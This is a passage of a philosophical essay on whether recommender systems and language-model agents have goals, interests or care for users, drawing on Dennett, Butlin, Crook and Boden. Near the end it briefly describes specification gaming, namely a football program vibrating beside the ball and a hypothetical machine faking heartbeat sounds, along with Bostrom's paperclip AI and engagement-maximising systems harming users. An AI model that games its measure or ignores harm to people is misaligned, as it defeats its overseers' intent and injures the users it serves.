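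We also can't tell from a ranking's consistency whose preference it expresses. A list of cities by population is consistent, but it doesn't express a preference for large cities. Netflix's predictions of how well titles will suit a member express that member's preferences, if they express anyone's.

### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more demanding standard, under which a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical account does. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

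*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and intentional descriptions of three systems. Physics explains a falling stone better than saying it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a strong case for the intentional stance, even when it isn't looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of numbers.

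In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses this standard for goals in a minimal sense, and treats goals as interchangeable with preferences or wants. On this view, a chess program has goals because describing it as trying to capture the queen helps predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't, because saying that it aims at correct answers adds nothing to a description of what it does.

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. It starts with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, then asks how probable each account made the behaviour:

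probability of agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the goal-based account assigns to everything the system did, and D is the probability that the mechanical account assigns to it. Suppose we watch ten recommendations, and the goal-based account assigns each a probability of 20% while the mechanical account assigns each 10%. A is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times D, and the probability that the system is an agent is 99.9%.

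Each account averages over many possibilities, so a vague account has no advantage just because it can fit everything. In the test, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent account has four possible goals, one for each balloon, while the device account has more than 100 trillion possible sets of rules for reacting to whatever is in front of the triangle.

The main advantage of this approach is that it attributes a goal to a system only when doing so improves predictions. People attribute goals to animals in the same way, without knowing much about their brains. The mechanical explanation of Amazon's item-to-item table is already short (count and divide), so attributing a desire to sell strainers to it adds nothing. In Rayner's case, assuming that the shop wanted a sale made predictions worse.

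But the result depends on who is predicting and which accounts they compare. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. They also leave out what Dennett calls the design stance, which predicts a thing's behavior from how its makers meant it to work. You can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without studying its circuits or thinking that it wants to wake you. The design stance often gives the best account of a recommender. An engineer learns more from the short description "it sorts posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions" than from "it wants me to argue". A user who has never seen the formula may still make better predictions with the second description.

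Other researchers draw different lessons from this dependence on the observer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) asks how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. As Xu and Rivera note, Orseau and colleagues tested their calculation only in small grid worlds, which are much simpler than a video site.

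### Choosing outputs for what comes later

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) looks at how a system came to produce its outputs. It starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system tracks red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because the state tracks them. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action.

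Butlin thinks these conditions are too weak, because AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs, also meets them. Training connected a pattern inside the network to the label "panda" because the pattern tracked pandas, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. An agent learns to produce some outputs because they lead to situations in which it can do well later. Supervised learning does not credit outputs for this, but reinforcement learning does, so YouTube's system could learn to recommend a guitar lesson because the lesson tends to bring viewers back the same evening.

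This gives Butlin a principled way to distinguish goals from functions. Training preserves parts of a network because of their effects, so the parts of both kinds of system have functions. But to explain why YouTube's system chose a video that would lead to less immediate viewing, we have to consider how much viewing a whole series of recommendations produces. The whole system then has a standard of success over time, which is what Butlin means by a goal. He adds that he isn't explaining what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

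YouTube's 2018 system seems to qualify as an agent, although it had no model of what viewers would do next. Butlin accepts a similar method, Monte Carlo control, which averages the total rewards that followed each action. The system would remain an agent if engineers stopped training it, because its outputs would still result from that training. Bandit algorithms generally don't qualify, since they learn which option yields the most reward in a situation that their choices don't change.

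On Butlin's account, two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they have goals, because they were trained differently. Suppose Google used supervised learning to train a perfect copy of YouTube's recommender. Both would show every viewer the same videos, but only the original would have a goal. Butlin accepts this, because later rewards shaped the copy's training data but the copy's own learning was not sensitive to them. This is a reasonable explanation of why the two systems produce their outputs, though a viewer who wants to know how they will affect her can ignore the difference.

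*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rival standard, roughly that an agent would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If guitar lessons stopped bringing viewers back, YouTube's system would recommend fewer of them after retraining. Without retraining, neither the original nor the copy would change. Whether the system counts as an agent therefore depends on whether retraining is part of the system.

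### Recommenders that retrain on their own effects

Engineers retrain a supervised recommender on people's reactions to what it showed them earlier, so its recommendations affect its later training data. AlexNet's labels, by contrast, never changed which photograph it processed next. This difference raises the question of whether such retraining turns a predictor into an agent.

Suppose a feed shows a woman ten posts about chess. She ignores the first eight, becomes interested and clicks on the last two. The next month she clicks on half the chess posts she sees. When engineers retrain the model, each of the first eight posts counts as "no click", so training lowers the predicted chance of a click for people who resemble her before she became interested. Yet those eight posts may have led to all her later clicks, and reinforcement learning over a long enough period would have given them credit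 for that.

The retrained model adapts to a change it caused, but it didn't learn to cause the change. Butlin's argument covers this case, because he says AlexNet's learning method would still have been insensitive to the sequence even if its outputs had affected its later inputs.

The case is less clear when a company also keeps whichever version has the most engaged users, because simulations by Krueger and colleagues suggest that this selection might favour a version that turns users into chess fans.

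Butlin allows that selection can create functions, but he argues that to have a goal, a system must also store information about how its inputs relate to later feedback and use that information when it modifies itself. A simple A/B test records only how each version did overall. The winning version may gain the function of keeping people engaged, much as natural selection gave the heart its function, without gaining a goal. If engineers work out why that version won and use what they learn in the next one, the team and its software together come closer to meeting Butlin's condition.

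Netflix's language-model ranker is harder to classify, because its training gives more weight to viewing that tends to bring people back, much as YouTube's training makes larger updates when more reward follows a recommendation. Butlin could reply that Netflix's engineers worked out what brings people back and built it into the training weights, so the ranker itself learned nothing about it. But YouTube's engineers also wrote the program that added up later rewards. The difference between the two seems too small to decide whether a system has a goal.

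### Degrees of agency

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, avoids a single yes or no. He rates a recommender like YouTube's, which he takes to be a neural network rewarded for viewing time, on eight properties:

| Property | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Training fits its outputs to one measure |
| Structural coherence | High | Training adjusts all its parts together |
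| Learning | Fairly high | It learns users' tastes from sparse data, but needs more examples than animals do |
| Flexibility | Moderate to high | It adapts to each user but can't develop new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Low to moderate | It runs unsupervised but acts only in response to users |
| Coherence over time | Low to moderate | It can plan a sequence but has no lasting memory |
| Reflection | Very low | It can't examine its goals or reasons |
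| Embodiment | Very low | It has no body to control or maintain |

These properties tend to occur together in animals, but Crook's profile shows that software can have some without the others. A recommender can pursue a measure effectively without being able to evaluate whether it is worth pursuing. Crook acknowledges that the ratings are rough, and they don't establish how much of each property a preference requires. The profile also depends on which properties are listed. Dung's list has five dimensions, including planning and the ability to affect the world without help, and omits embodiment.

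The high rating for goal-directedness is also questionable. Crook gives it because training fits the system's outputs to an objective, but AlexNet's training did that too. Training a system on an objective doesn't establish that the trained system has a goal, and Butlin tries to fill that gap.

Dung distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal. In goal-directed control, a system represents possible outcomes, their value and how its actions lead to them, then chooses the best action. In habitual control, it has only learned which actions tend to lead to reward in which situations. YouTube's 2018 system seems closer to habitual control. If Google had decided that music videos no longer counted towards the reward, the system would have kept recommending them until engineers retrained it, whereas a person who wanted the reward would have stopped as soon as she heard about the change.

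### Working against goals that the system doesn't represent

Crook's profile is part of an argument about harm. People have what he calls higher-order goals, such as health or a career, which they choose on reflection and pursue over time. He calls a system adversarial towards a person if it behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on that person acting against those goals.

A recommender can act as if it wants a user to lose sleep without having any preference about her sleep. Suppose a nurse with an early shift plans to stop watching at eleven. The recommender has no record of her shift, her plan or her need for sleep, but it has learned that a certain kind of video tends to keep people like her watching. Her chance of feeling rested at work is 80% if she stops at eleven and 30% if she watches until two, but the extra three hours raise the system's reward.

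Viewing time also rises when people do something they intended to do, such as practise the guitar. A recommender that maximises viewing time is therefore sometimes adversarial towards some people and useful to others. Crook's example is excessive use, and he thinks the definition probably applies there.

He also suggests that people lower their guard because a recommender has no body or movements that would make them recognise it as an agent. A notice might help them take more care. He acknowledges that this is the most contentious part of his argument. The evidence he cites is only suggestive, and shows that people react differently to a system when researchers describe it differently.

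### The four systems compared

Crook rated only a YouTube-type system, so the other entries in the last column extend his reasoning.

| System | Consistent ranking | Intentional stance | Butlin's criterion | Crook's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's item-to-item method | Yes | A goal adds nothing to "count and divide" | No, because it only counts purchases | Low on almost everything |
| Netflix's sequence model | Yes | "It predicts her next title" does better than a goal | No, because it learns one answer at a time | Learns and adapts, but with low autonomy and no reflection |
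| Twitter's engagement ranking | Yes | "It wants replies" helps users more than engineers | No for the ranker, less clear for the company's whole process | Similar to Netflix's, but more directed at engagement |
| YouTube's reinforcement learner | Yes | A goal helps explain choices that pay off later | Yes, for rewards within four to ten hours | High goal-directedness, low to moderate autonomy, very low reflection |

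If a consistent ranking is enough for having preferences, all four systems have them, but so does a broken thermostat, so we learn very little from saying so. Only YouTube's system has a good case for meeting the more demanding standards, because it learned to choose videos partly for what they made possible later.

Even there, the system at most preferred more of its reward over the next few hours. The reward didn't include Google's advertising income or the viewer's opinion of her evening, and the system couldn't consider whether the reward was worth having. A viewer who said that YouTube wanted her to keep watching that night would have been roughly right about the software, but it was the company that wanted to keep her as a customer for years.

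### Whether the platform has the goal

A recommender's output depends on users whose clicks supply the data, engineers who test changes, and managers who choose what to measure. The goal may belong to this whole system rather than to the recommender alone, as an ant colony can build a nest that no single ant has planned.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether something counts as an agent always depends on an observer's choices, including where to draw its boundary. They give Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. If the boundary is drawn around Twitter's ranking model alone, the system is a predictor. A wider boundary also includes the retraining, the A/B tests and the people who set how much weight a reply gets in the ranking. If engagement falls, this larger system can change the model, the weights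 or the page, so it pursues engagement by varied means even though the model alone does not.

A platform's users needn't share its goal. In the ESP game, an online game from the early 2000s, pairs of strangers scored points by typing the same word for a picture. The players wanted points, but they also produced accurate labels for a large collection of images. Similarly, a woman who replies to a cruel post may only want to defend someone, but her reply also helps the platform find posts that get replies.

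The management theorist Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" makes this idea too easy to apply. It implies that one of X's purposes was to show the poor videos that Musk apologised for. What an arrangement corrects is a better sign of its goal. X's staff would treat a sudden fall in viewing as a fault to repair, but probably nobody would worry if X showed fewer poor videos.

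The platform's behaviour also has a simpler explanation. The managers want revenue, so they pay engineers to build software that raises engagement. These people's preferences may explain all of the behaviour, without a further preference belonging to the platform as a whole. This seems right when staff deliberately choose a result, as may have happened when Amazon favoured its own stock. It works less well when a platform steers people in ways that nobody there intended or noticed. But a result that nobody intended can also be an accident, so showing that the platform was aiming at it requires evidence of correction or learning.

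Including users in the arrangement is also difficult because, although they supply its data, many would object to its aims if they knew them. It seems more natural to say that the company has the goal and uses their data to pursue it.

### Recommenders built on language models

In *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues survey research on recommenders built around language-model agents, which can break a request into steps, use tools such as web search, track constraints and revise their suggestions. The number of papers they found rose from about 30 in 2024 to about 90 in 2025. They describe a shift from "models that rank" to "systems that pursue goals", but stress that many current systems still produce a ranked list.

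Suppose a traveller asks such an agent for a week in Japan for under $2,000. It finds a flight for $1,100, finds that its first choice of hotel would cost $1,050, and looks for a cheaper one. We can predict the new search much better by assuming that the agent is trying to stay under $2,000 than by using any practical description of its network. The intentional stance therefore works better for this agent than for any of the four older systems.

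The agent may be less consistent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue against presuming that language-model agents can sustain coherent goals, because they inherit language models' unpredictability and tendency to make things up. An agent might prefer a quiet hotel to a central one, then reverse that preference when the traveller rewords her request. Amazon's table of similar items would not do this, although there is much less reason to think it is pursuing anything.

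On Butlin's criterion, whether a system has preferences depends on how it was trained. He argued in 2022 that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect what they see next. When such a model writes a long answer, each word becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to choose words for their effect on later inputs. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train many language models on tasks with several steps. If the reward for a complete holiday plan also strengthens the model's tendency to do the early search that made the plan possible, the model is learning from the search's instrumental value.

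The case for preferences may be stronger for systems that plan ahead. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their surroundings to search through possible futures can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A travel agent that compares several possible weeks before booking one might qualify, if it meets his other conditions. An agent with a lasting memory could also be more coherent over time, which would change Crook's profile. But a chatbot starts acting only when someone prompts it, as Dung observes of ChatGPT, and this keeps its autonomy low.

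Some of these agents work for the shopper. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, expect agents to receive many recommendations in place of people. They think this works best when the person can state her preferences, the agent can check the result and little is at stake. Reordering printer paper fits these conditions well, unlike choosing a present for a sister. If an agent always buys the cheapest paper that meets its instructions, the shop's log will show a consistent preference for cheap paper. That preference may come from the shopper's instructions, or from a rule the agent used because her instructions were incomplete.

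The travel agent's goal comes from the traveller, and perhaps also from a booking site that told it to favour certain hotels. The goal could still be the agent's own, since engineers chose YouTube's reward too, and people get many of their aims from others. But the agent drops the $2,000 limit as soon as the traveller changes her mind, and it has a different goal for the next customer. YouTube's system pursued the same reward with every viewer until engineers retrained it. The newer agent can pursue a goal in far more sophisticated ways, but there is less reason to think it has a lasting preference, unless its training also gave it aims that it pursues whatever the customer asks for.

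## Whether they have interests, and whether they can care about users

YouTube's 2018 recommender is the most likely of the four to have a goal, but a thing can have a goal without being better off for reaching it. A chess program tries to win, in a minimal sense, but losing isn't bad for it. A thing can also have needs without having interests. A car needs oil, but if the engine seizes without it, the driver is worse off, not the car.

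### What it takes to have interests

Many philosophers think that only sentient beings, those with conscious experiences that feel good or bad, have interests. On this view, starvation is bad for a dog because it hurts and ends the dog's pleasures. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin describes sentience as arguably sufficient, and possibly necessary, for a being to matter morally.

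Others think that a being needs only desires to have interests. A woman whose friends mock her behind her back seems worse off even if she never finds out, because she wanted real friends. If so, a system that wanted things without feeling anything might have interests too. But the woman is sentient, so her case shows that a being with feelings can have interests beyond those feelings, but doesn't show that a being without feelings can have any.

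On the desire view, YouTube's system might have an interest in more clicks and viewing over the next few hours. If the engineers started recording every minute of viewing as ten, the total reward would rise tenfold, while the best videos to recommend would stay the same. It is hard to believe that the system would then be ten times better off. A defender could reply that the system wants the viewing itself, however it is recorded, but this choice seems arbitrary because training responds only to the recorded number.

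On a stricter view, only robust agents have interests, meaning agents that can set their own aims, weigh reasons for them and revise them. None of the recommenders comes close to meeting this standard. Crook rated a YouTube-type system very low on reflection, and Amazon's table of similar items can't reflect at all.

### Whether a reward could feel good

The word "reward" suggests a treat, which raises the question of whether YouTube's system felt something when a viewer kept watching. According to Butlin, for a conscious state to count as an experience that feels good or bad, it has to pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object. It also has to push the system towards treating that thing as good or bad, either immediately or through learning, as pain makes you stop touching a bruise and fear makes you back away from a cobra. More tentatively, Butlin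 adds that the state should feed into further thinking and not cause the action directly, since someone who turns left at a junction purely from habit isn't evaluating the junction.

A reward signal in training often fails these conditions. In the simplest case that Butlin discusses, a program uses the reward to adjust the network only after the network has processed an input and produced an output. The reward therefore can't affect how the network processed that input. If any experience of the input as good or bad would have to occur during processing, the network has no such experience. YouTube's system fits this description well, since the training program worked from a log of what viewers had done hours earlier.

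A recommender's scores aren't promising candidates for pleasure or pain either. Butlin thinks that the values Q-learning assigns to possible actions, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, are more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure or pain, because they come at the end of the evaluation. A score that the software uses only to sort a list also comes at the end.

Some other systems are better candidates. AlphaGo, for example, has a network that evaluates future positions, and those evaluations influence its moves even after training. Butlin also mentions transformers that receive their past rewards as input and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Netflix's language-model ranker is a little like this, because the history it receives includes a member's thumbs-up ratings, which affect what it recommends next. But each thumbs-up is evidence that the member enjoyed something, and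 the ranker can use it to predict what she will watch without enjoying anything itself. A system that met all of Butlin's functional conditions would still have to be conscious, and nothing in the design of these recommenders gives much reason to think they are.

One objection would rule out all of these systems because it holds that only living things, which maintain themselves, have the interests that good and bad experiences require. Butlin replies that animals also have good and bad experiences about events outside themselves, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could copy the internal processes involved. He assumes that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires life will deny that such a copy would feel anything.

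### "Computers don't give a damn"

Care, in the full sense, is concern for another's good for its own sake. Writing about language in 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells his story of a friend whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" lowered her jeans to pull it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", variously suggesting simplicity, stupidity or bashfulness. Haugeland argued that a translator must appreciate her embarrassment to choose the right one, and that only a being with a sense of self can do that.

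As a prediction about translation, this has not held up, since language models can now translate such stories. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) had already objected that a system could simulate this kind of personal involvement without having it. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends Haugeland by treating care and responsibility as conditions for understanding anything. On this view, a fluent translation wouldn't prove that the model understood the story. The drawback of this defence is that no performance, however good, could count against it.

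Haugeland later explained giving a damn in terms of responsibility. In his interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he says that someone who didn't care whether theory and observation conflict couldn't be a scientist. He also says that people can refuse a rule they think is wrong, but a computer can't refuse its highest-priority program. One could object that a person who refuses is just following a higher-priority rule of her own. Haugeland calls this idea "absurd, and even vile", which is a weak argument against it. Still, his contrast fits recommenders. Twitter's ranking model had no way to stop promoting replies on the ground that they were making people miserable.

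The computer scientist Terry Winograd thinks Haugeland's remark is just as true of large language models. In *Machines of Caring Grace* (Winograd, 2024), he argues that care is a foundation of human meaning and not a form of intelligence, so making a system more intelligent doesn't bring it closer to caring. He compares AI to a bureaucracy, where a clerk says she understands your concern but the rules require something else. Organisations design bureaucracies this way to keep personal judgement out. That has advantages, since a clerk who cared might favour the people she liked. But the woman who replied to a cruel post has no way to tell Twitter's ranking system that she was only defending someone.

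### Boden's argument from needs

The philosopher Margaret Boden gave a reason why machines don't care. Boden, in *Robot says*, her 2018 essay, begins with a Henry James character who helps a friend dutifully for years, although she never really matters to him. Nothing matters to an AI system either, Boden argues, because computers can't have needs. As the Michael Dukakis Institute's *robots wont take over the world because of their lack of emotions* summarises her case, living creatures seek the food, warmth and sleep that keep them alive, whereas a machine's goals come from people. Applied to recommenders, her argument runs roughly like this:

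1. A being can care about someone only if things can matter to it.
2. Things can matter only to a being with needs of its own.
3. Recommenders have no needs of their own.
4. So recommenders can't care about anyone.

The weakest part of Boden's argument is the link between mattering and needs. A dying man can care whether his grandchildren will be happy, even though their happiness after his death meets none of his needs. Boden could answer that a creature that had never needed anything wouldn't have come to care about anything. Rousse (2025), in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, similarly suggests that people probably care because they are fragile, mortal and dependent on one another. These points may explain where human care came from, but they don't show that care couldn't arise in another way.

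"Need" is also ambiguous. If it means anything that a machine must have to keep running and acts to obtain, then a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low has a need, though few people think that anything matters to it. If it means something whose absence is bad for the being itself, then saying that machines have no needs comes close to assuming that nothing matters to them. The blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) asks on what grounds Boden can rule out needs in future AI. It also quotes her complaint that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro begs the question by assuming that AI systems can care about their own preservation. Both objections have some force, because neither side has shown what it takes for something to matter to a machine.

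The premise about recommenders is well supported on either meaning. They require electricity, but nothing in their published designs acts to secure it, and there is little sign that losing it would be bad for them. Boden's argument therefore gives some support to the view that today's recommenders don't care, but it doesn't settle whether future machines could.

Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, expects that people will eventually invent machines that care. He imagines an AI responsible for the servers it runs on. Besides monitoring their condition, he thinks, the AI would have to be bothered by a failing server, and repairing the server would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother. He says he doesn't know how to specify this.

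### Care as conduct

Boden's first premise looks almost true by definition, but some philosophers think care depends on conduct. In *Care is in the Air*, Meacham and Studley argue that a medical robot could help create an "environment of care" whatever goes on inside it. At a minimum, the robot would have to move in ways that show attention to signs of vulnerability, respond to them appropriately, and give the patient reason to expect this to continue.

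Meacham and Studley point out that nobody has direct access to other people's inner states, yet people still have caring relationships with one another and with animals. Nurses sometimes feign calm to soothe a frightened child, and the child is still well cared for. If inner feelings aren't necessary in these cases, Meacham and Studley see no reason to require them of a robot.

But something can matter even if we can't observe it directly. If a man discovers that his family pays an actor to visit him every week, he has learned something important about the friendship, however kind the visits were. Henry James's character also gave real help. Conduct may be enough to determine whether a person receives good care, but not whether anyone cares about her.

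Sparrow and Sparrow raise a related objection, that people feel cared for by robots only because they mistakenly believe the robots have feelings. Meacham and Studley reply that the patient's experience is real even without that belief. They have more trouble with responsibility, because being responsible seems to require that one can suffer a penalty for failing, and a machine with no concern for its own existence may have nothing to lose. Their simplest answer is to drop responsibility from the definition and settle for reliable behaviour.

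Even on this generous view, recommenders fall short of caring about their users. Watching until two in the morning can be a sign that a viewer is vulnerable, but a system that maximises viewing counts the extra hours as success.

Engineers can build systems that take on a person's goals more directly. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does, infers their goal and adopts it. Eighteen-month-old children do something similar when they open a door for an adult whose hands are full. A recommender also draws inferences from behaviour, but usually to improve a metric the company has chosen. Christian argues that adopting someone's goals is only part of care, because carers also help in ways nobody requested and sometimes refuse requests. A parent may refuse a child a fifth biscuit, for example.

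### A test of responsiveness

Researchers could test for a weaker form of care, responsiveness to a user's good, without settling what goes on inside a system. A system is responsive in this sense if it tracks evidence of what is good for the user, changes its output when that evidence changes, and accepts less engagement when engagement conflicts with the user's good.

Suppose a streaming service asks some members each morning whether they regret what they watched, and trains a model to predict the answers. It then ranks programmes like this:

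score = predicted minutes − w × chance of regret

Suppose a streaming service scores each title by the minutes a member would watch, minus a weight w times the chance that she regrets watching. A thriller would keep her watching for 60 minutes with a 50% chance of regret, and a documentary for 40 minutes with a 10% chance. If w is zero, the service ranks the thriller first. If w is 100, the thriller scores 10 and the documentary 30, so the service recommends the documentary and gives up 20 minutes of viewing. The order switches when w is 50. The weight is therefore the number of minutes the service will give up to prevent one regretted evening. If later surveys put the chance of regretting the thriller at only 15%, its score with w at 100 rises to 45 and the service ranks it first again.

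The published designs meet parts of this test:

| System | Evidence beyond clicks, viewing and purchases | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's 2003 method | Product ratings, used to choose what to look up | Nothing reported |
| Netflix's recommender | Thumbs-up ratings | Some viewing, in favour of retention |
| X's 2026 ranking | Blocks, mutes, reports and "not interested" | Some engagement, but X hasn't published the weights |
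| YouTube's 2018 system | None reported | Nothing reported |
| Carroll and colleagues' penalised simulation | Estimates of people's tastes without its influence | About 30% of engagement |

The simulated system comes closest to caring about its users, if people's uninfluenced tastes are a fair guide to what is good for them. Netflix's result is harder to interpret, because a company that gives up some viewing tonight to keep a subscription next year may lose nothing overall. Members who regret their late nights but would never cancel are a better test. If Netflix steered them towards watching less at night, it would be giving up viewing for their good with no obvious return.

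Amazon's shopping assistant can be responsive to a customer in a narrow way. If she has told it not to rebuy sunscreen too soon, it forgoes a sale, but presumably it wouldn't if she hadn't thought to mention it.

Passing the test still wouldn't amount to caring. Spivak imagines a computer that is in charge of a patient and measures its success by whether it can detect a heartbeat. It could install a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A person who cared would rush to the bedside, because caring about someone means continuing to respond to her actual condition when a measure no longer reflects it. If X's app did count video viewing time twice, its feed had a milder version of this problem. The software went on promoting poor videos, and people had to notice that the number was wrong.

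Rousse would go further. In *Language, Technology, & Care* (Rousse, 2025), he claims that you can't properly tend to what matters while trying to optimise and control it, which suggests that no choice of w would do. That seems too strong. A nurse can adjust a drug to bring a patient's blood pressure to a target and still care about him, provided she stops when he looks ill despite a perfect reading. A recommender has nothing that would make it stop optimising when its target is met but the user is doing badly.

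### Indifference and hostility

A machine can do harm without wanting anything bad. Boden wrote that robots won't take over because "they certainly won't want to", according to The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). But Rousse discusses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an extremely capable AI with the sole goal of making paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips, including people. The AI has nothing against people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

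A recommender that keeps a nurse up before an early shift does harm for the same reason, on a much smaller scale. If one video would bring 30 minutes of viewing and another 30.1, it picks the second whether she loses one hour of sleep or five, because even the smallest gain in what its objective measures outweighs any loss in what the objective omits.

A hostile system would choose a video that kept the viewer awake even if another video would bring more viewing. A responsive system would accept less viewing to protect her sleep, and an indifferent one would not accept less viewing either to harm her or to protect her. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender showed people articles they disliked in order to get more clicks later, so it was not hostile in this sense. None of the evidence about real recommenders suggests that any of them gives up engagement to make people worse off.

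Indifference is easier to correct than hostility, at least in principle, because the system won't resist when engineers add users' sleep to the objective. But the engineers first have to know about the harm, and they need a measure that people or software can't easily satisfy in some useless way. Christian describes a football-playing program that earned a small reward for taking possession of the ball and learned to vibrate next to it, taking possession many times a second.

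### Who owes users care

Harvey (2024) argues that AI developers have mostly built tools without motivations of their own, so the blame for the risks may belong entirely to the human users. For a recommender, those users can't be the viewers, because a viewer who stays up until two using the service didn't choose what it maximises. The blog post *Cold equations in the care vacuum*, replying to Boden, suggests a better answer: the priorities and assumptions of a system's designers fill the space where care would be. The company employs those designers and can change the objective.

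Some people have a legal duty to look after another person's interests. A lawyer must generally put her client's interests ahead of her own in the matter she is handling, and must avoid or disclose conflicts between them. She can fulfil this duty without feeling any affection for her client, and being fond of him wouldn't excuse her taking a secret commission. A company could likewise owe its users something close to care, even if neither its software nor its managers felt anything for them.

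The comparison between platforms and lawyers is imperfect because clients usually hire a lawyer for a purpose they can state, whereas many people open an app with no purpose in mind. A lawyer can also talk to each client, while a platform has millions of users and often serves advertisers or sellers as well. In that respect a platform may be more like a shop, where people don't generally expect an assistant to send customers to a cheaper competitor.

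The case for a duty gets stronger as people rely more on a company's advice and become less able to check it. Customers can ignore a box of suggested products fairly easily. They have more reason to trust an assistant that Amazon compares to a personal shopper who already knows them, especially if it buys things on their behalf. A human personal shopper would be abusing that trust if she favoured her own stock without telling the customer.

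Such a duty wouldn't forbid profit, since lawyers charge fees and a ranking that favours profitable products can still help shoppers. The company might have to disclose that its ranking favours those products, check whether users regret their choices, and act on what it finds. It would also be better for the company to ask people what they want than to decide for them, because lawyers advise their clients but leave the decisions to them.

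Even a sincere commitment to users can harm other people. Rousse gives the example of Amazon, whose devotion to customer satisfaction led to dangerous and humiliating conditions for workers. A company that owed care to its shoppers would still have obligations to the people who pack their orders, just as a lawyer may not lie to a court to help her client.
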